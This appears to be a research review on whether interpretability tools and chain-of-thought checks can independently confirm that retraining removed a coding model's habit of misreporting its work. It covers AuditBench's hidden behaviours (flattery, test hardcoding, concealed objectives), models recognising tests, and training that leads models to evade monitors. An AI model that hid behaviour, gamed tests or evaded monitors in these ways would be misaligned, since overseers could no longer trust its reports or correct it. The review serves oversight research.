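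They also describe a problem called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, in which case its answer is no more independent of the transcript than that of a person reading it. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that can't describe its planted trigger, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

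### Steering and ablation

These techniques change a model's activations so that the researcher can see how its behaviour changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations as the model runs, and ablation removes one. In the talk on his team's change of approach, Nanda described how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had appeared completely aligned in Anthropic's tests, but it had noticed that they were tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on one saying it was talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference from its activations seemed to stop it from believing that it was in a test, so they could use the tests again.

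An intervention can show that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe can't. But the researcher first has to find the direction, usually from a pair of contrasting prompts, a probe, a lens or a dictionary, and so has to start with a hypothesis. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction can be useful for steering even if the model doesn't rely on it. If the engineer steered the coding model along the direction from her deception probe, she would be testing the same idea of deception that had guided the repair.

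### Comparing the model with an earlier version

A developer who kept the model from before fine-tuning can compare it with the fine-tuned version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, it averaged each model's activations over the samples and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. It then translated the difference into words with the logit lens and a similar tool, and used the difference to steer the model. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes showed traces of cooking vocabulary even on unrelated text.

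The researchers gave these readings to a language model acting as an investigator and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was about. It identified specific details over 30 times better than investigators that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, so they may come from overfitting to narrow data.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces another version of the idea, which subtracts one model's weight matrices from the other's and keeps only the strongest component of the difference. This isolates the behaviour that fine-tuning implanted.

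The engineer always has an earlier version of the model, because the repair started from it. Comparing the two would show her what the retraining changed, including unexpected side effects. But if the tendency to misreport survived the retraining unchanged, the comparison wouldn't show it, because it is present in both versions. She could avoid this by comparing the repaired model with a version from before it learned to lie, if she knew when that was.

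### Tracing behaviour back to the training data

The last family of methods analyzes the model's training data. When Anthropic asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective, their techniques included this kind of analysis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from their autoencoder suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

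This approach needs access to the training data and some idea of what to search for. In experiments with the deliberately flawed Haiku model, an automated investigator that could search only the data from the first stage of training found the made-up Oxford study almost immediately. Investigators that could also search data from later stages did worse, because they mostly searched the later data. The search returns documents, and someone still has to establish that the model learned the behaviour from them.

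Inspecting the original training data can't confirm a repair, even as a held-out method. Retraining can't disguise that data, but any documents that taught the coding model to misreport its work are the same after a successful repair as after a failed one.

### Counting them

The table below groups twelve of these techniques by what each needs, such as labelled examples or a dictionary of features, to get from the data it reads to a finding. The middle columns show assumptions that techniques in different groups can share.

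| Technique | What it reads | Treats concepts as directions | Needs labelled examples of the problem | A language model words the result | Group, by what it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | Yes | Yes | No | Labelled examples |
| Non-linear probe | Activations | No | Yes | No | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Yes | No | Usually | Feature dictionary |
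| Attribution graph | Activations | Yes | No | Usually | Feature dictionary |
| Logit lens | Activations | Yes | No | No | The model's vocabulary |
| Jacobian lens | Activations | Yes | No | No | The model's vocabulary |
| Activation oracle | Activations | No | No | Yes | A trained describer |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations | No | No | Yes | A trained describer |
| Comparison of activations | Activations of two versions | Yes | No | Often | An earlier version |
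| Comparison of weights | Weights of two versions | Yes | No | No | An earlier version |
| Search of training data | Training data | No | No | Often | Training data |
| Steering or ablation | Activations, which it changes | Yes | Often | No | None of its own; it borrows a direction |

By this criterion, the twelve techniques form six groups. A stricter criterion, based only on the source of the evidence, gives three: activations, weights and training data.

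A good argument for the stricter count is that activations depend on the prompt. If the coding model lies only in long sessions when nobody seems to be checking, and the engineer examines it on short ones, a probe, an autoencoder, a lens and an oracle could all miss the problem. A longer session might reveal it, but more methods from the same column would not.

Eight of the twelve methods rely on the assumption that concepts are directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that linear probes and sparse autoencoders may miss information that a model stores non-linearly. A linear probe missed such information after Fel and colleagues edited their bird classifier. If a repair caused the coding model to represent its lying non-linearly, the methods that share this assumption could all fail for the same reason.

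Several methods also depend on language models. These models label the autoencoder's features, supplied the first training data for the natural-language autoencoders, and wrote the questions used to train the improved oracle in the study by Bauer and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their describers into question-answering oracles using a set of questions and answers that Karvonen and colleagues had also used. If the language models behind these materials make the same mistake about what a deceptive model's activations should contain, several methods could inherit it.

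However, methods with the same input can fail on different problems. In the experiments on the flawed Haiku model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder on activations from the same layer, using only general data. Investigators with the natural-language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, while the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Cunningham and colleagues found that filtering prompts through a probe that needs little compute before passing them to a stronger classifier sometimes worked slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. They attributed this to uncorrelated errors, although they had trained the probe and the classifier on the same kind of data.

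Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the natural-language autoencoder from copies of the flawed model, so it may already have contained knowledge of the made-up study. Building it this way was an advantage, but it could become a weakness after a repair, because an autoencoder built from the repaired coding model would also copy whatever the retraining did to that model. If the retraining had taught the model to describe its false reports as honest, the autoencoder might do the same.

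There are therefore probably more than three distinct methods but fewer than six. Only tests on models with known flaws can show which methods miss the same problems, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours for such tests. The engineer has fewer methods to choose from than the table suggests. She has already used labelled examples to diagnose the problem, the training data can't confirm a repair, and a comparison with the version just before the repair can't show what stayed the same. That leaves the feature dictionary, the lenses and the trained describers, which all read the same activations.

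### Why people propose the chain of thought and behavioural tests

Neither of these reads the model's internals, which is much of their appeal as held-out checks. They don't depend on directions, a dictionary or the layer the engineer chose, so a repair that merely changes the pattern of activations behind a lie doesn't affect them. If the coding model reports that its tests passed when they failed, rerunning the tests can show that the report is false, even if every probe gives it a low score.

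Some evidence also suggests that tools for reading activations add less to what the transcript shows than expected. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict from a transcript whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Versions of this predictor that could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did no better than the one that had only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the researchers caution that the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones. Bauer and colleagues likewise found that in many settings, though not all, reading the chain of thought gives the same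 insight as their oracle.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer. The model declined, and its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. Their autoencoder's description of its activations, however, included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". They couldn't check directly whether the model believed this, but such descriptions became more frequent when they steered the model towards believing that it was in a test, and less frequent when they steered it away.

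Behavioural tests also count as held out only if they differ from the training used in the repair. The company retrained the coding model on examples of honest reports, so testing it on similar tasks would amount to scoring it on its training set. The engineer would learn more from tasks those examples didn't cover, such as a long session in which nobody is likely to rerun the code's tests.

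## How often do the methods miss a known problem, and do they miss the same ones?

Suppose the engineer keeps an activation oracle out of the diagnosis and repair, then uses it to check the coding model. A clean result means little unless the oracle would have detected any lying that remained after retraining. The oracle's miss rate is the share of models with a problem that it wrongly passes. Researchers can estimate this rate only on model organisms, which have a deliberately planted flaw, by counting how often investigators using the oracle miss the flaw.

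### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic exercise in which four teams of human investigators examined a model with the same concealed objective as the flawed Haiku model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams discovered it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, while the others also had its weights and training data.

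The game showed that investigators with enough access can find a concealed objective. But it used only one flawed model, and the teams combined several techniques, so it gives little evidence of how often any one method, such as a sparse autoencoder, would miss a problem on its own.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). The agent won 42 per cent of the time. Some of the misses were due to luck, since the same agent with the same tools sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The 58 per cent miss rate is also for a single flaw, and the agent might find a different flaw every time or never.

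*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This result doesn't rule out a high miss rate, because a procedure that misses 63 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained these models to hide the sabotage.

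### AuditBench

AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to show one behaviour each. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some hardcode the expected answers to a programming test and present the result as a complete solution. This last behaviour is close to what the coding model does.

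The researchers made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. They then trained all the models not to confess. For half, they used only examples of answers that gave nothing away. For the other half, they also penalised confessions, which made the models more secretive.

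The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set let it chat with the model, and 12 of them added one more tool. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows results for some of the sets, averaged over all 56 models.

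| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour | Runs that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written in bulk by another AI | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Answers whose opening words another AI had fixed | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% | 69.1% |
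| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

The three most successful tools don't read the model's internals. The five interpretability tools were an autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than without them.

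Some of these misses were probably the investigator's fault. On the models that hardcode test answers, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for the hardcoding. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

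The engineer's task is easier in one respect, because she already knows that the coding model used to misreport its work and doesn't have to guess what the problem might be. Sheshadri and colleagues note that it is easier to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis than to think of the right hypothesis. A 60 per cent miss rate in AuditBench therefore doesn't mean that a held-out oracle would miss 60 per cent of failed repairs. AuditBench also can't provide a false alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

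The researchers also accidentally introduced a flaw. In 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled, the model finished its answer and then wrote a made-up reply from the user. They traced almost all of these cases to the stronger training against confession, where about 11 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message as the answer to imitate. They corrected the data, retrained the models and ran the experiments again. A tool that detects something odd in a model organism may therefore be detecting a by-product of its training.

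### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied whether tools help to explain behaviour without planting flaws in the models. Their system, CHIVE, ran open models on 4,714 prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, and sampled 30 answers to each. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a short piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

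The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim was true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or fewer. The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true. Versions of the predictor with an interpretability tool could query the tool up to five times.

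On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor's AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with the oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. The researchers varied the number of queries, improved the prompts and tried other predictors, but none of this produced a gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

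The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the improvements and mistakes roughly cancelled out. In one case the predictor got wrong, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value of an unrelated tool, and Gemma had copied it. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point mentioned listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default value would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

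A more worrying result for a held-out check is that the descriptions added very little to the transcript. For a subset of the claims, a language model searched the descriptions for anything that supported the proposed cause. It found some support for 47 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones, so the descriptions did carry information. But adding this evidence to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001. If the engineer had already read the coding model's transcripts, a tool like this might tell her almost nothing new.

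Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their autoencoder to explain odd behaviour, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the explanation the autoencoder had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

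CHIVE doesn't measure a miss rate for misaligned dispositions. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic usually uses these tools to answer other questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. They still believe the tools are useful for those questions, but want people to treat causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive. They also barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the activations, because that would nearly amount to running the experiment, but the engineer may change either.

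The benchmark *Pando* (2026) tests when interpretability tools add anything to prompting, using models built to explain their own decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting alone matched or beat every interpretability method. That result probably doesn't apply to the coding model, because it misreports what it did.

### Why planted flaws may flatter the tools

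Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped investigators with fine-tuned models. They think the tools worked better on those models because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. To find a secret word that a model is hiding, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that appears in the activations but not in the conversation. In the behaviours that CHIVE found, the cause was already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations stood out.

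*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measured how much activation differences help an AI investigator work out what a model was finetuned on, using 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An investigator that could see the differences and send five prompts to both the original and finetuned models identified the general subject of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An investigator that could not see the differences did so in 39 per cent, even though it could send 50 prompts.

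The advantage shrank when the training was more realistic. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no investigator's average grade was higher than the grade for identifying the general subject. They detected minimal or no traces of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once. A tool that scores 91 per cent on narrowly trained models could therefore miss flaws much more often in models that picked them up during normal training.

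Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting versions showed the quirk about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might have seemed to work better on one version just because its quirk was stronger.

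The most realistic of the seven training methods was to rewrite part of the data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than the others. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another flawed model were usually much harder still. The other training methods ranked differently by difficulty depending on the quirk, the tool and the type of model.

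This makes it difficult to quote a tool's miss rate without saying how the researchers made the models. The coding model probably learned to misreport its work while it was learning many other things, so the more realistic versions are likely the better guide. But they are much smaller than the coding model would be, and nobody knows how far the results carry over to it.

### How often both methods miss

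Even if the engineer knew the miss rates of her diagnostic and held-out methods, she wouldn't know how often both miss the same problem. That also depends on whether the held-out methods tend to miss the same problems as the diagnostic ones.

Let *a* be the miss rate of the diagnostic method and *b* that of the held-out method. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses across flawed models, so that *r* is zero if knowing that one method missed a flaw tells you nothing about the other. The covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. The standard deviation of a miss is √(a(1−a)) for one method and √(b(1−b)) for the other. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which rearranges to:

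joint miss rate = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

If each method misses 30 per cent of flawed models, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21r. The share of models that both miss is 9 per cent if their misses are independent, about 18 per cent if the correlation is 0.43, and the full 30 per cent if it is 1.

The engineer is mainly interested in the models that the diagnostic method missed, since the held-out method has to catch those. If the two methods' misses are independent, the held-out method also misses 30 per cent of these models. At a correlation of 0.43 it misses 60 per cent, and at a correlation of 1 it misses them all, so running it doesn't help. How much a clean result should change her mind also depends on how often the held-out method raises false alarms.

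The correlation between two methods' misses can't reach 1 when their miss rates differ. Suppose the diagnostic method misses 30 per cent of flawed models, and the held-out method misses 10 per cent, all of which the diagnostic method also misses. The correlation is then only about 0.51, even though the two methods together still miss 10 per cent, the same as the held-out method alone. Because a correlation of about 0.5 can occur with complete overlap, it is safer to report the joint miss rate as well.

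### Lessons from redundant software

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. To make critical systems safer, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. If the versions failed independently, and each failed once in a thousand inputs, any given pair would fail together only once in a million.

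Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that separate development doesn't guarantee this. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is more likely to defeat any team. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs:

joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

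Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, and versions that share nothing except the task fail together at a rate higher than the product of their individual failure rates.

The same reasoning applies to interpretability methods, with flaws in place of inputs. Suppose half of all flaws are so obvious that no method misses them, and each method has a 60 per cent chance of missing each of the others. Each method then misses 30 per cent of all flaws. Two methods both miss 36 per cent of the harder half, or 18 per cent of all flaws, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.43 even though neither method influences the other.

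Adding more methods would gradually catch the remaining flaws in that example, but it might not in others. Suppose instead that about 15.5 per cent of flaws are invisible to every method, and that each method independently misses about 17 per cent of the others. As before, each method misses 30 per cent of all flaws, and two methods both miss 18 per cent. The table compares the two examples with a case where misses are independent across all flaws.

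| Number of methods | Missed by all if misses are independent | Missed by all if half the flaws are hard | Missed by all if some flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 10.8% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 15.5% |

So a developer who measures the overlap between two methods still can't tell what a third or a fifth would add. For that, she needs to know whether some flaws are just hard to find, or whether the methods share a blind spot that more methods of the same kind wouldn't remove.

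John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

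With Susan Brilliant, they later traced the failures to specific faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, so parts of the problem were harder than others. Others had made apparently different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. They concluded that small changes, such as having teams use different programming languages, would probably not have reduced the shared failures much. Replacing a linear probe with a slightly different one may be a similarly small change.

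Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller gave a more hopeful analysis in 1989. If teams use different development methods, an input that is hard for one approach may be easy for another. The covariance between the two kinds of difficulty then replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Because this covariance can be negative, two versions could in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently. An engineer choosing a held-out method should therefore look for one that has trouble with different flaws than the other methods do, not just one that somebody else developed.

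### What is known about shared misses among interpretability methods

Very few published studies seem to measure how often different methods miss the same problems. AuditBench comes with success rates for every tool on every model, but Sheshadri and colleagues use them to compare tools and don't calculate how often the tools fail on the same models. Their totals aren't enough to work this out. For example, activation oracles and one kind of steering each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They could have helped with the same eight, leaving six where neither helped, or they could have had as few as two in common.

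The results for individual behaviours are more informative. One set of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents, with the milder training against confession, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. None of the interpretability tools helped with another set of models, which gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

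If both tools missed this favouritism every time, the autoencoder's average miss rate over the two behaviours would be 75 per cent and the oracle's 56 per cent. Assuming that chance in one run doesn't affect another, both would miss in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.5. These figures are not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours to illustrate how much the right tool can matter.

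The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens probably all missed the behaviour because the researchers ran them on activations from the same 50 general prompts. If a model favours Anthropic's researchers only when it thinks it is talking to one, those activations may contain little evidence of it. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it had the model write messages in the user's place. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of testing how the model treated them.

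Tools that get their evidence differently can also fail on different behaviours. In models that agree with users even when the users are wrong, the investigator found the problem in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with summaries of Petri's transcripts, which come from longer simulated conversations. In models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, it succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 37 of 64 with Petri. If runs fail independently within each behaviour, both approaches would miss in about 14.5 per cent of cases, averaged over the two behaviours. If each approach instead missed independently at its own average rate, the figure would be 15.6 per cent. Littlewood and Miller considered it possible for different methods to fail together less often than independence predicts, and this small difference is in that direction. But these are two chosen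 behaviours, and neither approach is an interpretability method.

Szablewski and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they ran an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on the same models. The models with realistic training were often hard for several tools, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's argument. But how the other training methods ranked in difficulty varied with the tool, which suggests that a model's difficulty depends partly on the method examining it. The two lenses had similar scores, partly because they are the same calculation at the model's last layer. A developer who used one to diagnose a problem and the other to confirm the repair would partly repeat the same measurement.

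The tools in CHIVE also tended to err in the same direction. When a tool changed the predictor's answer about an edit that mattered, it usually moved the answer towards "no effect". This happened in 67 per cent of such changes for the oracle, 76 per cent for the sparse autoencoder and 82 per cent for the natural-language autoencoder. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered, although it rose on edits that didn't. If an engineer asked whether some feature of a coding session still led the model to lie, all three tools might push her towards answering no. However, the same predictor read the output of all three tools, and it may have caused some of this shared tendency by treating the absence of a clue as evidence that an edit had no effect.

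### An experiment that would measure the overlap

Researchers could get a first estimate from existing material. They would have each method answer the same question, such as whether a model shows a particular behaviour, about the 56 AuditBench models and some models with no planted behaviour. For each pair of methods, they would count the flawed models that both caught, only one caught and both missed. From these counts they could calculate each method's miss rate, the joint miss rate and the correlation between their misses. They would use the models with no planted behaviour to measure how often each method raised a false alarm.

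An experiment to measure whether the methods miss the same problems would have to change two parts of AuditBench's design. In AuditBench, the investigator could chat with the model whichever tool it had, so what it learned or failed to learn from chatting affected its results with every tool. The same language model also interpreted every tool's output, so problems it failed to recognize would look like overlap in what the tools missed. The new experiment would have to test each method without chat and use different readers or a fixed scoring rule.

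Repeated runs would help separate luck from difficulty. If an oracle finds a behaviour in half of its runs, running it again will probably correct many of the misses. If it misses a behaviour in all 16 runs, running it again probably won't help, and the researchers can check whether the other methods also miss it every time. Averaging each method's results across runs for each behaviour would give them something close to Eckhardt and Lee's θ, and they could check whether the same behaviours are hard for different methods.

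The small number of behaviours is a more serious limitation. The four AuditBench models with the same behaviour are related, so the benchmark has closer to 14 independent cases than 56. With 14 cases, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is roughly 0.5 either way, too wide to tell independent methods from ones that overlap substantially. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 400 different flaws. Researchers should also plant some flaws during ordinary training, as Szablewski and colleagues did. Otherwise, the methods might appear to agree only because they all detect the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

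Such an experiment would measure how much the methods' misses overlap on models that nobody had yet tried to repair. If training against one method during a repair also weakens another, their misses could be more correlated afterwards than they were in the experiment.

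## Does training against one method spoil another that was held back?

The retraining that lowered the score on the engineer's deception probe may also have changed what an activation oracle would find, even though nobody ran the oracle until afterwards. Researchers call this feedback spillover, which happens when training against one proxy weakens a different one or leads the model to evade it.

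Spillover can affect a held-out interpretability method because the method examines the model itself, which the repair has changed. In the spam filter example, holding back the 1,000 test emails is enough to protect them, because they stay the same whatever the filter learns.

### Training on answers alone

Baker and colleagues found that pressure on the chain of thought made it less informative. They suggested that developers penalise only a model's final answers, leaving its written reasoning as a held-out check. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reasoning stays reliable under that rule.

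The experiments used three tasks in which a model was rewarded for a correct result and penalised if its final answer showed a certain behaviour. In one, the open model Qwen3-8B submitted its solution to a script that also contained the correct answer. The answer was random, so the only reliable way to get it right was to read the script. The model was penalised if its output mentioned doing so. In another, a smaller model received a hint containing a randomly chosen answer and was penalised for mentioning the hint. The third asked a model to factor the derivative of a polynomial and penalised it for writing the derivative out in full.

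The researchers ran the same check on the chain of thought but never used its result in training. In all three tasks, averaged over ten runs, the models kept getting the reward while the check on the reasoning detected the behaviour less often. The polynomial task is perhaps the weakest evidence, because its prompt included examples of a method that doesn't need the full derivative, and a model might have switched to that method. The other two tasks don't have this problem, since their answers were random.

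Drori and colleagues trace the effect to how reinforcement learning updates a model. Let *c* be the chain of thought, *y* the answer, *T* the reward for the task and *P* the penalty on the answer. The update to the weights is then proportional to:

(T − P) × [∇ log π(c) + ∇ log π(y | c)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability. The penalty multiplies both terms in the square brackets. A chain of thought that tends to lead to an unpenalised answer therefore becomes more likely, even though no monitor read it. The second term changes the weights that produce answers, but the same weights also produce the reasoning, so a habit learned for answers can carry over to the reasoning.

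Each cause has its own remedy. The researchers can delete the penalty from the first term, which they call reward targeting. They can also have separate models write the reasoning and the answer, an idea from Kokotajlo. Using both remedies removed the spillover in the script task without reducing reward and recovered most of the lost information in the polynomial task, but in the hint task it reduced reward almost to zero.

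This matters for the proposal because Kokotajlo considered the chain of thought the best candidate for a held-out test. If the company penalises the coding model for false reports, it also puts some pressure on the reasoning behind those reports, even if it never trains on the reasoning directly. Drori and colleagues ask companies that rely on the chain of thought in a safety argument to explain how they dealt with this spillover.

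### Six proxies in one coding task

In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, published an experiment on spillover between quite different kinds of proxy. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems that required it to pass one visible test. The model could solve the problem honestly or cheat by writing code that returned the expected result. The problems and much of the method came from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of training against deception probes.

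The model's reward, apart from a small penalty for long answers, was:

reward = R − λS

The reward is R − λS, where R is 1 if the code passes the test and 0 otherwise, S is the suspicion score from 0 to 1 that one chosen proxy gives the answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In runs where the model stayed honest, it passed the test at most about 60 per cent of the time, so honest work earned around 0.6 on average if the proxy gave it a score near zero. A cheating answer earned 1 − λS, which was more than honest work only if the suspicion score was below about 0.4 with λ at 1, or about 0.8 with λ at 0.5. The researchers wanted some models to end up cheating, so they tried both values and a schedule that raised λ from 0 to 1 during training.

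The researchers compared six proxies. Four came from two language models, Claude Haiku 3 and a DeepSeek model, which each rated how suspicious an answer was, once from the code alone and once with the chain of thought as well. On example solutions before training, Haiku had an AUROC of 0.9 and the DeepSeek model had 0.99. The other two proxies were linear probes, one trained on people's honest and cheating solutions to these same problems and the other trained to detect deception using different data. The researchers penalised the model with one proxy at a time, recorded the scores of the rest, and ran controls with no penalty.

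The design suits the engineer's question because the researchers could tell which answers were cheating, regardless of how a proxy scored them. When measuring average changes, they also counted only runs in which the model had cheated more than 10 per cent of the time at some point. Those are the cases in which a held-out method needs to work, since it has nothing to find if the repair has succeeded.

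### Evasion and degradation

The researchers distinguish two ways a proxy can fail. A model evades a proxy when its cheating answers get lower suspicion scores than before, and a proxy is degraded when it has become worse at telling cheating answers from honest ones.

AUROC, the chance that a random cheating answer scores higher than a random honest one, measures this ability and doesn't depend on where anyone sets the threshold for raising an alarm. The researchers mostly used a related quantity from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the distance between the average score of cheating answers and the average score of honest ones, measured in standard deviations:

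d′ = (average for cheating − average for honest) / standard deviation

If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5. Unlike AUROC, d′ has no upper limit, so it can still show changes in nearly perfect proxies.

Suppose a monitor gives cheating answers an average score of 0.80 and honest ones 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The d′ is 6, and a threshold of 0.50 catches nearly every cheating answer. After training, the averages are 0.45 and 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The d′ is still 6, so the monitor separates cheating from honest answers as well as before, but the old threshold now catches only 16 per cent of cheating answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would restore the monitor's original performance.

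In practice the engineer might struggle to find the new threshold. She would need sessions from the repaired model that she knew to be honest and others she knew to be dishonest. She can identify these by rerunning the code's tests. For a disposition that can't be checked this way, she may have no labelled sessions and would have to use the threshold she chose before the repair.

### What happened to the proxies that were held back

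The models seldom evaded the DeepSeek monitor. They cheated only when the penalty was very low, and the few cheating answers that got lower scores often got 0.9 instead of 1.0. Training against the monitor also seemed to make most of the other proxies better at separating cheating from honest work. If that result holds up, including a strong monitor in the training reward can improve the held-out checks.

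Training against weaker monitors did more damage to the held-back checks. Models that learned to get lower scores from Haiku 3 on one version of the text also tended to get lower scores from it on the other version. Training against Haiku 3 seemed to degrade the probes too, although nobody had trained against them. So if a developer uses a cheap language model to monitor training and saves a probe for the final check, the probe might be less useful by then.

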